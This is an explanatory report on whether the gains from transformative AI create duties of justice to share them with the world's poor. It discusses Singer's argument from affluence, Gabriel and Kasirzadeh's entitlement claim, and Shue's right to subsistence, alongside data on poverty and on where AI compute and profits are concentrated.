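# Whether affluence creates duties of justice to share the gains from transformative AI

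## What is being asked, and the facts behind it

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether rich people owe poor people anything as a matter of justice, or whether giving is only generous. Wealth of any origin can raise this question, but this report is about wealth from artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, most of them in one country, may gain enormously from AI while about one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, on less than 3 dollars a day. The report asks whether those people, or anyone else, are entitled to demand a share of the gains, and from whom.

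Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The most capable systems in this range could do all economically valuable work. Extreme gains are profits or growth from AI that are large relative to world output. Affluence is a broader term, because a person, company or country with much more than it needs is affluent whatever the source of its wealth.

The question belongs to distributive justice, which concerns who should have what share of income, wealth and opportunities. Philosophers mostly discussed it within single states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) dates the sustained debate about justice across borders from 1971, when John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls set strict limits on inequality within states but none on inequality between them, which many readers found hard to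 accept.

### Three separate questions

Suppose a shareholder in California has grown very rich from AI shares, a farmer in Mozambique lives on 2 dollars a day, and the two have never dealt with each other. Does the shareholder have a duty to give anything to the farmer, or to people like the farmer? If so, is it a duty of justice? And does it require only that they have some minimum, or does it entitle them to a share of the fortune? People who argue about AI wealth often confuse these questions, and so treat a good argument for helping the poor as if it showed that the poor are owed a fraction of the profits.

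One view is that there is no duty to share, so giving is admirable but a shareholder who acquired the money honestly does nothing wrong by keeping it. Few philosophers go that far when the need is desperate and helping is easy. One reason is Peter Singer's principle that people ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything comparably important. Even Thomas Nagel, who ties distributive justice to the state, accepts that we owe "some minimal concern" to people threatened with starvation. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes that passage with approval.

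The kind of duty makes a practical difference. A duty of beneficence is a duty to help others. On the usual understanding, the giver has some choice of whom to help and how much, and nobody may force the giver to fulfil it. A duty of justice is a duty to give people what they are entitled to. They may demand it, and usually somebody may enforce it. According to Loriaux's *Kant and Global Distributive Justice*, philosophers broadly assume that duties of justice also take priority when the two conflict. If the shareholder has only a duty of beneficence, the money may go to flood victims in Bangladesh instead, and the farmer, who gets nothing, has no complaint. Neighbours may think the shareholder mean, but no court or tax office may step in on the farmer's behalf. If the duty is one of justice and the shareholder does not pay, the shareholder wrongs the farmer. The farmer would also owe no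 thanks for the money, because the shareholder already owed it.

Enforcement is not a perfect test, because governments tax their citizens to pay for foreign aid that many of its supporters would still call generosity. Loriaux also points to Immanuel Kant's remark that the inequalities of wealth which allow some people to be benefactors, and leave others in need of them, come mostly from the injustice of governments. Someone who gives away money that he holds because of an injustice is closer to returning it than to giving it. So we cannot tell which duty the shareholder is fulfilling without knowing how the fortune arose. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) raise a similar worry about the term "benefit sharing", which in AI policy means deliberate efforts to give other countries access to AI's resources, services or profits. They write that speaking of benefits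 appears to deny the "extractive roots" of the profits.

When the duty ends depends on whether the poor have a floor claim or a share claim. A floor claim is a claim to stay above a fixed minimum, *m*. It entitles a poor person with income *y* to *m* − *y* as long as *y* is below *m*, and to nothing after that. A share claim is a claim to some fraction of a gain, *G*, so it grows as *G* grows, whatever *m* is.

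Suppose, with invented numbers, that bringing everyone up to the minimum would cost 200 billion dollars a year, and that the world's poor, if they have a share claim at all, are entitled to 5 percent of the gains from AI. If the gains are 1 trillion dollars, the share claims come to 50 billion, less than the 200 billion in floor claims. If the gains are 20 trillion, the share claims come to 1 trillion, while the floor claims are still 200 billion. A share claim can therefore be worth less or more than a floor claim, depending on the size of the gains. If there are no gains, the share claim is worth nothing, but the floor claim is unchanged.

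Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that what counts as a minimally decent life depends partly on the technology of the age, so if AI makes better health and schooling easier to reach, people may become entitled to more of both. This rising floor is a little like a share of the gains, but it depends on what a decent life requires rather than on the size of anyone's profits.

A claim of justice can be a claim to a minimum rather than a share. The claim to subsistence, which Henry Shue defends as a basic right, is one example, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call claims from human rights "capped" for this reason. They regard claims of beneficence as uncapped, since wealth can keep doing people good long after their basic needs are met. Someone could thus owe the poor a little as a matter of justice and much more as a matter of beneficence, and only the part owed as justice could be demanded and enforced.

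### When wealth is the ground of a duty

The ground of a duty is the fact that makes the duty exist. Other facts only make it easier to fulfil. A man who borrowed 1,000 dollars and then wins a lottery no longer has the excuse that he can't repay the loan, but he owes the money because he borrowed it. A lottery winner who never borrowed owes the lender nothing, however rich he is.

Much of what people say about AI wealth fits this pattern. "They can afford it" is a good reply to a company that pleads poverty, but it does not explain why the company owes anything. For affluence to be the ground of a duty, the wealth itself must be the reason the duty exists. If the shareholder and the farmer shared no state or economic order, neither had harmed the other, and the farmer had contributed nothing to AI, would the shareholder's fortune still give the farmer a claim?

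An intermediate position, probably the most common one, is that need creates the duty and wealth determines who has to fulfil it. Somebody must act because the farmer is hungry, and the shareholder is a suitable person to do so because she can help with little sacrifice. Her affluence matters a good deal on this view, but it does not matter that it came from AI. An equally rich heir to an oil fortune would have the same duty. One can test this view by imagining that everyone has risen above the minimum while the gap between rich and poor stays as wide as before. If the farmer still has a claim, something other than need must also help explain it, perhaps the gap itself or an old wrong.

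### Poverty and AI wealth at the end of 2026

The World Bank's *Poverty* overview puts the number of people in extreme poverty at 811 million in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, explains that having less than 3 dollars a day is associated with going short of basic needs such as food and shelter. Such counts are estimates, because many countries do not survey household spending every year, but it is clear enough that progress has stalled. The World Bank projects that more people will be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today unless growth per person picks up. Mahler calculates that if countries stay on their present paths, the rate will rise from about 10 percent to about 15 percent by 2050, which is more than 600 million additional people. About half of the world's poor live in eight countries, and in five of these, including Mozambique, poverty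 has increased over the past decade.

Most of the countries that are stuck suffer from conflict, poor economic management or corruption, so they lack more than money. But the world could afford a floor of 3 dollars a day even before transformative AI. Paying each of the 811 million people the full 3 dollars every day would cost about 890 billion dollars a year, in the purchasing-power dollars that the World Bank uses for its poverty line. That is less than one percent of world output in the same dollars. The true shortfall is smaller, since nearly all of these people have some income, but the cost of reaching them would be extra. If poor people have a floor claim, they therefore have it already, and extreme gains from AI would only weaken the excuses for ignoring it. A share claim on those gains, by contrast, would be new.

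Few companies and countries are in a position to collect such gains. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, whose combined capacity is called compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves some 18 percent for all other countries. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though the underlying data miss some chips. Google alone held roughly a quarter, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent almost all of their compute from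 such companies. Chip ownership is only a rough guide to who will benefit, because users everywhere gain from cheap services and many ordinary savers hold shares in the five companies. It is a better guide to where profits would first arrive, and so to who might be the duty-bearer, the party that has to fulfil the duty.

By late 2026, it was mainly chip suppliers that were making large profits from AI. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, reported net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, about twice the figures of a year earlier. The developers of the best-known models were still losing money on their operations. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to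 Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Some of NVIDIA's profit therefore comes from money that investors have put into AI in the hope of later returns. In the wider American economy, output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It is unclear how much of this came from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on analysis from June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge the effect on aggregate productivity small so far and think the recent pickup likely has older causes. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A shift of income from workers to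 the owners of AI would cause such a fall, but so would several other things.

The extreme gains have not happened yet. Four quarters like NVIDIA's latest would make about 260 billion dollars, well under half of one percent of world output. Claims of much larger gains are forecasts. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested in November 2026 that AI could keep growth substantially above its long-run average (Rugaber, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, 2026). Some economists go further and model an economy in which machines do all the work. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says poorer countries could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly close gaps in electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments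 and leases worth about 895 billion dollars, nearly all for computing, which is good evidence of what its managers expect but weaker evidence of what will happen.

### The claim that everyone is entitled to benefit

Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh published a very broad answer to the question in July 2026. Their Central Claim is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to making it. A mere opportunity to benefit is not enough, so one cannot reply that poor people are free to buy the product like anybody else. A material benefit is also different from a say in how companies and governments run the technology, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people may well have a right to as well. The claim covers technologies that change many aspects of life and promise enormous value, so it might not apply to AI if AI turned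 out not to be one of them.

Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of the company with the most compute in the estimates above. If the argument succeeds, his employer would be among the first candidates to bear the duty to share, though this does not make the argument better or worse.

The Central Claim goes beyond a floor claim, because Gabriel and Kasirzadeh intend it to hold even if everyone's human rights were fulfilled. Yet it is less definite than a share claim, since it names no fraction. As worded, it might be satisfied by a modest improvement in everyone's life while nearly all of the new wealth stayed with a few owners. They rest it on five arguments, none of which they regard as decisive, but they think the five together are enough in most cases. That depends on the arguments supporting the same duty. If one supports a minimum that states must secure and another supports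 generosity from whoever is rich, both may be sound and the farmer in Mozambique may still have no claim to a part of the profits.

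## Singer's drowning child and the argument from affluence

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated 464 million pounds, and the world had given about 65 million. Britain had given just under 15 million, more than most countries, but had already sunk over 275 million into Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Peter Singer, then a philosopher at Oxford, responded with an essay arguing that people in rich countries act wrongly when they give so little. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints the 1972 essay with a later postscript. The essay inspired the founders of Giving What We Can, an organisation through which more than 11,000 people have pledged to give away a tenth of their income.

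Singer's central example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by can wade in and pull the child out, at the cost of muddy clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that he ought to do it, and that if he walked on he would be doing something seriously wrong. Singer thinks that the principle behind this judgement commits us to far more than we expect. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
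2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything "of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it.
3. Affluent people can prevent such suffering and death by giving money, and much of what they would give up is not of comparable importance.
4. So affluent people ought to give the money, and they act wrongly if they do not.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. A sacrifice is comparable, in Singer's sense, if the helper would cause something equally bad, do something wrong in itself, or fail to bring about an equally important good. This strong version of the principle requires people to keep giving until a further gift would hurt them or their dependants as much as it would help the recipient, which would leave them almost as poor as the refugees. Singer thinks the strong version is correct. He also offers a moderate version, which requires us to prevent something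 very bad if we can do so without giving up anything "morally significant". He thought hardly anyone could deny this version, and that it would still transform the way rich people live. But he left readers to decide what is significant. John Arthur, an early critic, pointed out that somebody could count even fashionable clothes as significant, and in the postscript Singer accepts that the moderate version makes the duty too easy to avoid.

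Neither version makes an exception for distance or for the presence of other people who could help, and Singer defends both omissions. Being near someone makes us more likely to help, and it used to make us better at helping, since a villager in England could do little for a starving stranger in India. That practical reason for favoring people nearby has gone now that relief workers can get food to a refugee in Bengal almost as easily as to somebody down the road, and Singer holds that we cannot impartially discount people merely because they are far away. The passer-by might feel less guilty about doing nothing if several others had noticed the child and were also doing nothing, but Singer thinks he would be no less obliged to help, since the child would still drown without him.

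Many people reason differently about money. They argue that if everyone in their position gave 5 pounds, the refugees would have enough, and that they have no reason to give more than others like them, so they need give only 5 pounds. Singer replies that this follows only if the others do give. When they don't, a sixth pound buys food that nobody else will pay for. What other people give can change how much a person ought to give, because it changes how much the refugees still need, but the mere fact that others could help does not.

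### Where affluence enters

On the strong principle, a person must help whenever what she would lose is not comparable to the harm facing the person in need. On the moderate principle, she must help whenever that harm is very large and her loss is insignificant. Getting richer makes her loss less serious, because losing 5,000 dollars matters less to someone who has millions, but it does not change the harm.

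Wealth therefore removes an excuse for not helping rather than creating the duty to help. A penniless farmhand who passes the pond has to wade in just as a billionaire does, since either of them can spare the muddy clothes, and a billionaire in a world where nobody needed help would have no such duty. Money also gives people the power to help at a distance, but a tenant who has saved 5,000 dollars for rent has that power too, and she is excused because using it would harm her.

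Singer's argument is the clearest example of the view that need creates the duty and wealth determines who can fulfil it at little sacrifice. It does not entitle the farmer in Mozambique to a share of the Californian shareholder's fortune. Under the moderate principle, the duty ends once nobody is in a very bad state. The strong principle can extend the duty further, because lesser troubles are bad too. Under both principles, what the shareholder must give depends on what people need and what she can spare, not on how much she has earned from AI.

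### What a life costs, and for whom

GiveWell, an American organisation that searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar, recommends four programmes most highly. Its *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life at 3,500 dollars for vitamin A supplements and 5,500 for mosquito nets, with preventive malaria medicine and cash incentives for vaccination in between. A net costs only about 6 dollars, but saving a life costs far more because most of the children who sleep under one would have survived anyway. GiveWell considers such estimates highly uncertain.

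Suppose a teacher has saved 5,000 dollars for a family holiday. Giving it to one of these programmes would save about one life. Giving 100 dollars, which might replace the muddy clothes, would pay for only about a fiftieth of a rescue. The pond example therefore makes helping look cheaper than it is for people on ordinary incomes. The strong principle still requires her to give the 5,000 dollars, because no holiday is as important as a child's life. The moderate principle requires it only if a year without a holiday is not a significant loss, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

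An engineer who has grown rich from AI shares is in a different position. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares of anyone who had worked there for two years, up to 2 million dollars per person. Before tax, that sum would save between 360 and 570 lives at GiveWell's average costs per life saved. An employee who reached the limit would still have owned shares worth at least 8 million dollars, at a price that valued the company at 61.5 billion. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market at 1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings, or 112 billion dollars at the listing price. They would keep 28 billion, an average of 4 billion each.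 Under Singer's strong principle, they have no reason to stop at 80 percent while lives can still be saved cheaply, since a person with 4 billion dollars can give away most of it without losing anything comparable to a life.

Sums of that size would raise the cost of saving a life, though. GiveWell directed 427 million dollars to charities in its 2025 financial year and expects to direct around a billion in 2026 (GiveWell 2026). It funds the best opportunities first, so GiveWell (2021) warns that lives may quickly become more expensive to save if much more money arrives. In its illustration, the first million dollars' worth of nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives at 5,000 dollars each, while the next 2 million saves 250 lives at 8,000 each. We therefore cannot assume that 112 billion dollars would save 22 million lives at 5,000 dollars each. But the need will not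 run out soon. More than four million young children die in poorer countries every year, and about seven in eight of them would live if death rates there matched those of rich countries. Even if the cost rose tenfold, to about 50,000 dollars a life, a billionaire could easily afford to save one.

### How much beneficence can require

Once the teacher has saved one child, she can save another with about the same sacrifice, and she can keep going. *Give Till It Hurts?* (Noggle 2009) follows James Fishkin in describing this as a dilemma. If a principle is strong enough to require one easy rescue, applying it to millions of people in need will take over a person's life. A principle weak enough to avoid this will rarely require anything. Letting people give extra weight to their own interests does little to resolve the dilemma. Suppose a man wants guitar lessons that cost 5,000 dollars and matter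 a quarter as much to him as his eyesight. At 2 dollars each, the same money would treat 2,500 people for trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness. To justify the lessons, he would have to count his own interests 10,000 times as heavily as a stranger's. Someone who did that could also refuse to spend a dollar to save a stranger's 10,000-dollar car from a fire.

Garrett Cullity, whose argument Noggle discusses, defends a limit on what beneficence can require us to give up. He starts from the fact that beneficence requires us to help people find friendship, happiness and independence, as well as to keep them alive. If two long-lost sisters want to meet and I have an address, I ought to pass it on. But nobody can have a duty to help people get what it is wrong for them to have. Cullity concludes that it is not wrong to have these goods, and so beneficence cannot require us to give them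 up. This conclusion is too quick, because my duty to pass on the address shows that the sisters may meet, but not that one of them may spend 5,000 dollars on the flight when the money could save a life.

Noggle also objects that, under any fixed limit, a woman who has already given the required amount could walk past the drowning child and do nothing wrong. Cullity answers that she can save the child and deduct the cost of the ruined clothes from her next donation. But this doesn't work if she has already given away a large inheritance and owes no further donations. Noggle argues instead that we must make other people's welfare one of the central projects of our lives, which we have some freedom to pursue when and how we choose but never finish. That seems closer to the truth, though it doesn't specify how much the teacher should give.

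Richard Miller, who also thinks Singer asks too much, proposes a principle of sympathy. It requires us to care about people in need, but only up to the point where caring more would bring "a significant risk of worsening one's life" (quoted in Slater 2021, *Miller's Tale*). Miller does not count small disappointments as worsening a life, but he does count giving up a worthwhile goal that a person identifies with, such as a deep understanding of music. Slater objects that the people with the most expensive goals are usually those who could afford to develop them. A woman who has set her heart on exploring every capital city in the world might owe almost nothing. Slater even imagines that Leona Helmsley, a billionaire famous for her meanness, enjoyed that reputation so much that being kind would have made her life worse. Miller can reply that people exaggerate how much such losses would hurt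 them. But he accepts that a man devoted to ultra-refined food and drink may keep the money he needs for it, which seems a good reason to reject the principle.

Singer does not deny that his conclusion is demanding. He thinks that if few people live up to it, this shows how self-interested they are, not what they ought to do. What sounds excessive also depends on what other people give, so a proposal to give half will sound absurd where a rich man who gives 5 percent of his income is considered very generous. *How Much for the Child?* (2011) disputes Singer's view of the pond case itself, arguing that in general nobody has to make more than a moderate sacrifice even to save a child dying in front of them. If so, it may be permissible for the teacher to stop after a gift or two.

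The engineer could not stop there, because a limit set at moderate sacrifice, or at the point where Cullity's goods are in danger, protects a full and interesting life, which costs much less than 10 million dollars. Only Miller's principle might protect a whole fortune. So the objection that Singer demands too much is serious when an ordinary earner makes it, but it gives little help to someone newly rich from AI.

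### Fair shares, nearness and harm

Liam Murphy holds that a duty of beneficence must not require more of us than it would if everybody complied. Noggle retells a reply by Richard Arneson, in which a hundred people are drowning, and Mel and ninety-nine other bystanders are standing beside a hundred life preservers. Mel throws one, and nobody else moves. On Murphy's view she may now stop, although ninety-nine life preservers are lying at her feet. Singer also rejects the fair-share view in "Asking Too Much?", a chapter of The Life You Can Save (2022). According to SuperSummary's *The Life You Can Save*, a study guide to the book, he accuses people who judge right action by fair shares of making a "fetish" of fairness. The other bystanders do treat Mel unfairly, as Murphy says, but if she stops for that reason, the people in the water suffer for the bystanders' wrong. Even on the fair-share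 view, a founder with billions owes a very large share if shares rise with the ability to pay.

Other critics think the pond is special because it calls for a rescue. The passer-by can see the child, the danger is sudden, and he will probably never meet another drowning child, whereas poverty is distant and constant. Chappell notes that Peter Unger thinks mere conspicuousness distorts many of our intuitions about aid, while Frances Kamm takes a contrasting view. To test distance alone, we can imagine that the pond is abroad and the passer-by can drain it by pressing a button, for the price of his clothes. Most people would say he must press it. Suddenness is harder to dismiss. Aksel Sterri and Ole Martin Moen compare the duty to rescue to informal insurance, in which we agree to help with rare disasters because any of us might suffer one. That would explain why the duty does not extend to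 lasting poverty, but it is an odd reason for saving a toddler, who cannot rescue anybody in return. The rarity of drowning children does mean that a policy of saving them demands little overall, so its relevance depends on how much morality can demand.

Larry Temkin, in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022), doubts that giving reliably prevents suffering. Money from abroad may make governments less accountable to their own citizens, draw capable doctors and officials into foreign charities, or enrich corrupt rulers. Similarly, if the pond's owner charged rescuers to use a rope and spent the money on digging more ponds, paying him would save this child but endanger others.

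Singer can accept that possibility, because his principle covers only aid that prevents something bad. The postscript that Giving What We Can reprints states that we have no obligation to give aid that is unlikely to work. GiveWell also tries to account in its estimates for the chance that its charities displace government spending, and it rates the evidence for three of its four top programmes as exceptionally strong. Proof that nets save children shows that a careful donor can do more good than harm, at least on the teacher's scale, but it does not show what decades of foreign money do to a health ministry. Temkin's worry is more pressing for someone about to give away tens of billions.

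### From rescue to sharing AI

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make beneficence the second of their five arguments that everyone is entitled to benefit from advanced technology. They begin with act consequentialism, the theory that people must always do what has the best results overall. On that theory, developers act wrongly if they could spread the benefits of AI widely and choose not to. Because many people reject the theory, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh then turn to a weaker principle, which requires people to bring about an enormous good whenever they can do so at "little or minor cost". They argue that developers of advanced technology can often do this.

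This principle extends Singer's from preventing bad things to achieving good ones. The duty can therefore continue after poverty has ended, but the drowning-child case no longer supports it. People who would condemn a passer-by for letting a child drown would not condemn him for failing to give a comfortable stranger a splendid week. Singer suggests that making others as happy as possible might be good to do but not wrong to omit. It would be hard to defend someone who refused to make a trivial sacrifice that would enormously benefit billions of people. But that judgement needs its own defence, and how widely it applies depends on which sacrifices count as trivial.

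Building advanced AI takes a huge amount of money and effort, so a developer may say that the condition does not apply. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should judge cost relative to benefit, and that even very large costs are fairly minor compared with the potential gains for the world. They acknowledge that Miller counts the absolute cost to each person, and add that good institutions could spread the benefits while still rewarding inventors.

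The weaker wording is attractive because it requires only small sacrifices. The reply that "minor" means minor compared with the benefit changes the principle. On that reading, a woman who sells her home to save ten strangers has made only a minor sacrifice. The principle is then very close to Singer's strong principle and is open to the same objection, that morality cannot demand so much.

But a company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on development may not need the reply. The money it has already spent on chips and training is gone whether it shares or not. Letting one more person use a finished model takes only some computing time, though the bill for a billion people would be large. When a company gives away 10 billion dollars, its owners bear the loss, and each may barely feel it if they are very numerous or very rich. The sacrifice could then be small even in absolute terms.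 That is harder to argue for a developer that is still losing money, as Anthropic was in late 2026, because anything it gave away then would have come from its investors or its research.

Investors also have to decide before they know how things will turn out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company must spend 300 billion dollars for an even chance of earning 700 billion, and will otherwise earn nothing. Its expected earnings are 350 billion, for an average gain of 50 billion. If it succeeds, it gains 400 billion and could easily give away 30 percent of that, or 120 billion. But when investors are deciding, an even chance of having to give away 120 billion is an expected cost of 60 billion, which turns the average gain into a loss of 10 billion. Investors who foresaw the duty would not fund the project, and there would be nothing to share. At 20 percent, the expected cost is 40 billion,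 which leaves an average gain of 10 billion.

Singer makes a similar point about countries. A country that gave away 40 percent of its output might slow its economy so much that it gave less in total than if it had given 25 percent. Under the beneficence argument, a company should likewise limit how much it shares only because sharing too much would do less good, not because it has a right to its profits. If gains from AI became extreme, they would probably far exceed what investors need in return for the risk. The beneficence argument would then be strongest, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could make it without weighing costs against benefits.

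### A duty without a claim

People usually treat famine relief as charity, so they praise those who give but do not blame those who buy new clothes instead. Singer thinks giving the money is a duty and not giving it is wrong. He leaves open whether to redraw the line between duty and charity or abolish it. He borrows a suggestion from the philosopher J. O. Urmson that people draw the line where they do because a society cannot last unless its members obey rules against killing and stealing, but can survive their indifference to foreigners. Singer says this explains the usual view but does not justify it.

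If Singer is right, helping is obligatory. It does not follow that the poor can demand help as a matter of justice, because a person can act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular. The teacher's 5,000 dollars could save about one of more than four million children. If she takes the holiday, she does wrong on Singer's view, but none of those children can say that the money was theirs. At the pond, where there is one child and one rescuer, the child may have a right to be saved, but Singer's principle covers only what the rescuer ought to do. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh face the same difficulty when they conclude that everyone is entitled to benefit, because an argument about what developers ought to do cannot establish that entitlement by itself.

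Enforcing Singer's duty needs a separate argument too. Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that, for Kant, beneficence is one of the duties that nobody has a right to compel others to fulfill. Singer, who is not a Kantian, wants governments to give many times more aid and considers preventing mass starvation abroad at least as pressing as upholding property rules at home. States uphold property by force, but this comparison does not by itself justify taxing the rich to feed the poor, because a need can be pressing without giving others a right to use force. People die for want of a kidney, yet hardly anyone thinks the state may take one from a healthy stranger. On the other hand, France and Germany punish bystanders who ignore an emergency when they could safely help. Anyone who wants to enforce Singer's duty has to show that taking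 a rich person's money is more like punishing the bystander than like taking the kidney.

Singer quotes Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that the surplus of the rich is "owed, of natural right, to the poor for their sustenance". On this view, affluence itself comes close to giving the poor a claim of justice, though only to sustenance. But Singer quotes Aquinas only to show that his own conclusion would have seemed less extraordinary in other times, and he does not argue for the natural right.

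## Shue's flower contract and the right to subsistence

Eight years after Singer's essay, the American philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that poor people do have a right to subsistence, and that it is as basic as their right not to be murdered or tortured. The book was partly a criticism of American foreign policy. In 1977 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had counted food, shelter, health care and education among human rights, but Shue thought the State Department still treated political rights such as voting as more basic.

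Shue imagines an isolated village where one peasant owns the largest piece of land. He is not rich, but his neighbours are poorer. He grows a quarter of the black beans sold in the village and is the only person there who hires labourers. A company makes him a generous offer to grow flowers for export using labour-saving machinery, and he accepts. Beans become scarce and their price soars, while the labourers who lose their work have less money to buy them. According to *Shue, Henry. "Correlative Duties". In Basic Rights* (2021), a reader's notes on the chapter, poor families can then no longer afford enough to eat.

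Neither the peasant nor the company broke a law or meant any harm, yet their deal caused the malnutrition. Shue thinks the families' right to subsistence was violated, even though it is hard to say who is to blame. He also uses the case to challenge the usual contrast between negative rights, which others respect by leaving people alone, and positive rights, which others fulfil by providing something. Before the contract, the families needed somebody to make sure that deals like this one would not leave them hungry, much as people living among thieves need police. They did not need free food. Police and courts cost money too, so Shue thinks it is a mistake to rank security above subsistence on the ground that security requires only restraint.

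Shue thinks most deprivation comes about as it does in the flower contract, through many decisions whose combined effects nobody fully predicts or controls. He calls deprivation accidental when the people who set up an economic system did not foresee it, and essential when they chose a policy knowing it would leave some people without the means to live.

### From security to food

On Shue's definition, people have a right to something when they can justifiably demand that society guarantee their enjoyment of it against standard threats. These are common, serious threats that people can do something about, not every conceivable danger. Suppose a man walks home every night through streets where gangs attack whomever they like. Even if nobody has attacked him yet, he does not enjoy a right to physical security, because only luck has kept him safe.

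Security is a basic right because people need it in order to enjoy any other right. If thugs can beat up anyone who attends a political meeting, nobody in that town enjoys freedom of assembly, whatever the constitution says. Shue argues that the same is true of subsistence, by which he means clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, sets out the argument in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

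1. If everyone has a right to one thing, and cannot enjoy it without enjoying a second thing, then everyone has a right to the second thing too.
2. Everyone has some rights, such as the right not to be tortured.
3. Nobody can enjoy any right without enjoying subsistence.
4. So everyone has a right to subsistence.

Someone who thinks that human beings have no rights can reject the second step, but Shue's opponents mostly accept political rights and doubt only the economic ones. Shue's first reason for the third step is that starving people may be too weak to go to a meeting or a polling station. The philosopher Simon Caney points out that this reason does not cover every right, because a person too weak to stand can still be equal before the law. Shue's second and better reason is that hungry people are easy to coerce. Someone with no other way to eat might agree to a limited amount of torture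 in return for food.

Wealth is not part of any of the four steps, so the villagers would have the same right even if the peasant had lost money on his flowers. Wealth does matter indirectly, because a threat counts as standard only if somebody has the means to remove it, and a richer society can remove more threats.

### Three duties

Shue holds that every basic right creates three duties: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from others who would deprive them, and to aid those who are deprived anyway. In the village, the peasant and the company might avoid depriving anyone by continuing to grow beans on some of the land. The government might protect the families by reviewing large changes in land use or holding a reserve of food. Shue does not insist on a particular remedy. If these measures fail, somebody has to feed the families. He says aid may be owed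 because of a special relationship, such as a parent's to a child, because other people failed to avoid or prevent the deprivation, or because of a natural disaster. People in actual societies need all three duties, though protection would be unnecessary if everyone avoided depriving others.

If Shue is right, the villagers have a claim of justice to food, which Singer's argument did not establish for the refugees from Bengal. A government that taxed the peasant to feed the villagers would be enforcing that claim.

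The families are entitled only to subsistence, however much the peasant earns. If, to use invented numbers, the contract earned him an extra 1,000 dollars a year and keeping them fed cost 300, they would be entitled only to the 300 dollars' worth of food, or to arrangements that made it unnecessary. This limit helps explain why people who disagree about inequality can agree about subsistence. In *Poverty and rights*, Nickel lists both Rawls and Shue among the philosophers who emphasise subsistence, although Rawls put no limit on inequality between countries.

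### What happens after the price rises

The philosopher Eric Mack dismissed the book in *Wrong about Rights*, a review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He complains that Shue never considers that neighbours might plant more beans if the price rose, that the peasant might spend his extra income on hiring a builder, or that jobs would appear in transporting flowers and making the equipment. Mack accepts that such changes can hurt people, but he thinks the poor have better prospects under free markets than under government programmes. Bas van der Vossen and Jason Brennan make a similar complaint about Singer's pond. They compare the global poor to capable swimmers whom a fence prevents from climbing out.

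Mack's questions are good reasons not to ban flower contracts, but they are weaker objections to a guarantee of subsistence. New beans take months to grow, and a small child cannot go without food that long. The factory that makes the machinery may be in a distant city, where none of the labourers will find work. If Mack is right that the village would soon recover, the guarantee would cost little, because few families would need it for long. On the invented numbers above, the peasant could pay the whole cost and still gain 700 dollars from the contract.

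### Whether other rights depend on food

Shue's third step has a more damaging problem, which he acknowledges in a note to the book. Mark Wicclair objected that a government might leave people without food yet prevent anyone from torturing them. Those people would seem to enjoy the right not to be tortured while lacking subsistence. If some offered to undergo torture in exchange for food, the government could outlaw the bargain. According to Tomalty, Thomas Pogge makes a similar point. Yonehara's *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (2021) lists Pogge among the critics who deny that any right is basic in Shue's sense.

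Elizabeth Ashford tries to repair the argument. She accepts that a state could ban torture contracts and leave people hungry, but points out that the ban would make those people worse off. A person who would accept such a contract needs food so badly that the torture seems worth it, and the ban takes away the food. Child labour is a real example, since a government that bans it without replacing the children's wages may protect one of their rights but leave them malnourished. Ashford concludes that an acceptable way of securing any right must include securing subsistence, since otherwise the protection may harm the person it is meant for.

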